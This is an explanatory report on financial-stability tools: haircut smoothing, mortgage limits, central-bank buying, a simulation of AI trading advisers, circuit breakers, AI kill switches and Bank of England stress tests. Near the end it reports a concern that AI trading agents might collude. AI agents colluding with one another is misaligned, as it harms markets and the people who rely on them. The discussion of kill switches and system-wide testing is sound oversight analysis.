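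European rules already tried to smooth these demands. They let clearing houses, which stand between the buyers and sellers of derivatives, choose among several methods, including charging 25 percent extra in calm times and using up the extra when risk rose. When a lender's model calls for a haircut of 10 percent, the same extra charge raises it to 12.5 percent. If the model's figure then rises to 12 percent, the lender can leave its demand unchanged. Without the extra charge, that rise would force a borrower who had borrowed the maximum to sell about 16.7 percent of its securities.

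The higher haircut also limits borrowing beforehand. A 12.5 percent haircut caps leverage at 8 instead of 10, which lowers the loop gain in the example to 0.35 and the multiplier to 1.54. However, borrowers can buy less in normal times. In March 2020, margins at European clearing houses still rose because volatility jumped by more than the smoothing could absorb.

Smoothing haircuts doesn't stop margin calls that follow from a lower mark. Lenders against private loans could agree to steadier contract terms, for example by using the average of the last four weekly marks. If a shared model wrongly cut a loan's mark from 100 to 92 for one week, the average would fall only to 98. If the fall was real, the average would take four weeks to catch up, and lenders would want a higher interest rate or a larger haircut for bearing the risk in the meantime.

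### Lending limits that ignore the boom

When a loan limit rises with the estimated value of a house, an overestimate lets the buyer borrow more. On the $400,000 house, an estimate 5 percent too high raises an 80 percent loan from $320,000 to $336,000. If the lender also limits loans to 4.5 times income, a buyer who earns $72,000 can borrow only $324,000, which keeps three quarters of the extra money from reaching the seller.

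Britain adopted a looser version in 2014, limiting loans of at least 4.5 times income to 15 percent of new mortgages. Incomes rise in booms too, but usually much more slowly than house prices.

Another method is to use an average of past values. Suppose prices have risen 8 percent a year for five years to reach $400,000. The average of the six annual values is about $333,000, so an 80 percent limit would allow a loan of about $266,000. This limit would also shut out buyers without large savings, which makes it politically difficult. International capital rules use a milder version for existing loans. They generally require banks to calculate the loan-to-value ratio from the value when the loan was made, so that a higher estimate doesn't reduce the capital a bank needs.

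Banks in Hong Kong generally lent no more than 70 percent of a home's value in the 1990s. House prices fell by more than 60 percent between 1997 and 2003, yet the share of mortgages more than three months overdue never exceeded 1.5 percent. The loan-to-value limit protected the lenders, though it did not prevent the boom. A limit that also excluded increases in valuations would do more to restrain a boom, but it would have to apply to every lender, or borrowers would go to whichever lender offered the largest loans.

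### Central banks as buyers

A central bank can reduce the price impact by buying assets. If it bought half of what firms had to sell, the price impact in the example would fall to 0.025. This would lower the multiplier to 1.29, the same as halving the firms' response would.

The Bank of England did this for the pension funds in 2022. It bought £19.3 billion of gilts over 13 working days. The yield on 30-year gilts dropped by about a percentage point on the first day, and the funds gained time to raise cash. The Bank had sold all these gilts by mid-January 2023. The US Federal Reserve announced in March 2020 that it would buy corporate bonds. Borrowing became much easier for companies well before the first purchase, and the Fed ended up with only about $14 billion of the bonds.

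These interventions suit a shared valuation error because a central bank has no margin calls to meet and can wait for the price to recover. The difficulty is deciding what the asset is worth. Gilts have market prices, and few people doubted that Britain would repay them. A central bank that offered to buy private software loans would need a valuation, and the sellers' valuations might all come from the model that made the error. Lending against the loans is safer than buying them. If a central bank lends 70 against loans marked at 100, it cannot lose money unless the loans turn out to be worth less than 70.

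Cecchetti and colleagues' proposals include changes to central-bank lending facilities and recalibrated capital and liquidity rules. But firms that expect central-bank lending to rescue them have less reason during a boom to limit their leverage or check a model that everybody else uses.

### Making automated sellers act differently

Firms can also change how they sell. The most detailed test of this is the October 2026 simulation by Kohli, an independent researcher working alone. It models AI agents that advise ordinary investors and trade for them, but it doesn't model official marks.

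In the main version, the advisers manage 5 percent of a market made up of 20 large American companies. The underlying share prices follow blocks of real daily returns from 1990 to 2022, so they include crashes. Kohli used the providers' consumer market shares and the 0.48 correlation between their models, both described earlier. The simulated clients trade about as often as real American households.

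Every adviser checks its clients' risk daily and trades at once. Half of the advisers reduce shareholdings when volatility rises above a target. Three in ten halve a client's shareholdings after a 15 percent loss. Clients also consult their advisers more often after a large market move.

Kohli measured tail liquidation, meaning how far the advisers' own trading pushed the market down in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods. It was about 1.4 percent when the advisers managed 5 percent of the market and about 2.2 percent when they managed 15 percent. Advisers that reviewed clients daily and acted immediately caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much tail liquidation as advisers with the same opinions that reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates.

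Kohli then changed one feature at a time while keeping the same price history, clients and opinions:

| Change | Effect on tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | About zero |
| More personal advice | 3 to 6% higher |
| Random noise added to each adviser's opinions | 0 to 12% higher |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% lower |
| Varying the risk triggers between clients | 52% lower |
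| Capping the advisers' share of trading on busy days | 35% lower |
| The last three together | 63% lower |

The cap limited the advisers' trades to 10 percent of a day's normal volume whenever they exceeded 20 percent. On its own, it restricted trading on about 15 percent of days. Combined with the other two changes, it did so on fewer than 1 percent of days, because the advisers seldom all tried to sell at once.

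Using models from different companies made no difference because the advisers' risk rules caused the market-wide selling, and those rules were the same whichever company supplied the model.

The best remedy depended on which rule the advisers followed. When every adviser used a volatility target, varying the targets cut tail liquidation by 65 percent, and slower trading cut it by 19 percent. When every adviser reduced holdings after losses, slower trading cut tail liquidation by 34 percent, and varying the loss thresholds cut it by only 8 percent, a difference that could be chance. Kohli's simplified theory had predicted the opposite. In the full simulation, volatility targets mostly responded to swings in the market itself, which slower trading could not reduce, while the loss rules caused large, abrupt sales that did less harm when spread out.

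Provider diversity limited the damage when one provider went wrong. In the test described earlier, false pessimism at the dominant provider lowered the market more than five times as far as the same error at one of ten equal providers. When all providers received the same false news, the market fell by about 1.2 percent whether there was one dominant provider or ten equal ones. Having several providers is therefore a useful safeguard against errors that begin inside one company, but not against errors that all the models share. The three trading measures reduced the fall from the shared false news to 0.64 percent.

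Kohli also replayed seven past market declines with advisers managing 10 percent of the market. The advisers would have added about 8.6 percentage points to the 2020 fall. With the three measures, they would have added 2.5 points, though the uncertainty range included zero. In the slow decline of 2008, the advisers made the market's low slightly shallower because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

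The 63 percent reduction is fairly stable within the model, staying between 59 and 70 percent under 14 alternative assumptions about factors such as price impact and the number of clients. The effect on clients' returns was too uncertain to tell whether they gained or lost.

The simulation's relevance to real markets is much less certain. Its advisers follow fixed rules that only imitate the similarity measured among language models. Nobody in it borrows, and it leaves out loans, bonds, and hedge funds that might buy when the advisers sell or rush to sell before them. The share of the market that AI advisers will manage is also an assumption.

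Staged selling also depends on having time. A client without debt can wait five days, but a fund with a margin call due tomorrow can't, unless its lender agrees.

Varied triggers are easier to apply to lending. The ten funds described earlier each owe 55 against loans worth 100 and promise to keep debt below 60 percent of the loans' value. If a shared model cuts that value to 90, debt rises to 61 percent and all ten break the promise. If their limits ran from 57 to 66 percent instead, only five would. But the fund with the strictest limit would breach it after a markdown of only 4 percent, so lenders would have to accept more frequent small breaches in exchange for fewer simultaneous ones.

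Kohli's results also suggest that supervisors should watch an index built from the advisers' total trading, market volatility and price impact. In simulated markets not used to build it, the index explained 56 percent of the variation in later tail liquidation, while the concentration of providers explained almost none. Platforms could add up their trading figures under encryption and include a little random noise, so that a supervisor would see the total but not any client's trades. With ten million clients, a trading cap based on the noisy total worked as well as one based on exact data.

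### Trading halts and kill switches

A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move too far. American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash and now halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent. This happened four times in March 2020. The pauses gave firms time to find cash and reassess prices but did not end the decline. On 16 March the index closed about 12 percent lower.

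Very short halts have sometimes worked. On 6 May 2010, share index futures in Chicago plunged within minutes as automated traders withdrew. The exchange's system paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. Buyers needed only a moment to reconsider because they had not changed their minds about what shares were worth.

China's experience in January 2016 was much worse. Its rule paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 percent. On 4 January, prices reached the second limit within minutes of reopening. Three days later, trading lasted less than half an hour, and regulators then dropped the rule. Investors who know a halt is near have a reason to sell before it, and the two limits were so close together that the first pause served as a warning to sell. AI agents that anticipate other traders could sell ahead of a halt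 faster than people.

Circuit breakers work by pausing trading, so they can't help an asset that doesn't trade, such as a private loan. The loan's valuation can drop 5 percent overnight without a sale, and a lender to a fund that holds the loan can make a margin call the next morning. Pausing trading in the fund's shares would not prevent the margin call.

The nearest equivalent for a fund is a limit on withdrawals, which has the same weakness as the Chinese rule if investors can tell when it is about to apply. American money market funds, which invest in short-term debt, could once restrict withdrawals if their easily sold assets fell below 30 percent of the total. In March 2020, investors withdrew money faster from funds close to that threshold. Regulators removed the link between the threshold and withdrawal limits in 2023. A limit that always applies, such as 5 percent of a fund each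 quarter, gives investors less reason to rush to withdraw on a particular day.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, suggested a new kind of trading halt for study in the June speech *Agents of change* (2026). It would let regulators restrict or shut down trading across a whole market when malfunctioning AI models are driving prices into a collapse. She also asked whether AI agents' objectives could include public policy goals. She raised both as research questions and did not propose rules. Three months later, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026).

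European rules already require individual firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their orders at once. This can limit losses from faulty software, which cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 while its staff looked for the cause.

A shared valuation model would be harder to switch off than a trading program. A firm whose trading program stops doesn't trade, but a lender whose valuation model stops still has to decide whether the collateral covers the loan, and may assume the worst. Someone would also have to notice the fault quickly, which is hard if the model undervalues loans by only 2 percent. A kill switch is a reasonable safeguard against a corrupted model that suddenly produces absurd values, but not against a gradual bias.

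An agent given a public objective, such as protecting the market, will get a worse price if it sells slowly while its competitors sell quickly. Firms would have a reason to choose agents without that objective unless a rule covered everyone. The objective also would not slow sales by a fund that had to raise cash by the next day.

### Testing the whole system

Firms can't judge these measures alone, because their collective behaviour can threaten stability even when each one manages its own risks well, as the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* notes.

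The Bank has therefore run multi-round stress tests. Firms first report what they would do in an imagined crisis. The Bank adds up their planned sales and borrowing, works out how prices would respond, and asks the firms to answer again. The first exercise, which finished in 2024, involved about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms. It showed that some funds were counting on loans that banks did not intend to make. A second exercise, under way in 2026, covers private credit and other private markets.

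Separately, the Bank of England is testing the risks AI poses to the financial system. In April 2026, Breeden told a parliamentary committee that the Bank was studying herding by AI agents that could amplify sell-offs (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). She rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened.

The main project, BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), began in June and brings together the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. It puts language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compares their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to learn which conditions make the models' choices more alike, and Breeden hopes the work will also test remedies.

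The project was still running in late November, when Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the Bank's financial stability committee considered the use of AI agents in critical financial functions limited so far. The committee warned that agents could move deposits and investments faster, leaving firms and regulators less time to react, even if every agent did what its owner intended. In the latest British survey, 46 percent of firms had agents that could act within set limits, and 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported that committee member Jonathan Hall was also concerned that trading agents might collude.

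Project Logos tests how AI managers allocate money, not how firms react to an AI model's valuations. The private-markets exercise includes real lenders and funds but is not mainly about AI. The Bank could combine the two by adding a round in which a shared model cuts the value of every software loan by 5 percent overnight. Firms would say which loan limits they would break, which lenders would demand cash and what they would sell first. The Bank could then repeat the round with smoother margins, varied limits or a released capital buffer, and compare the sales.
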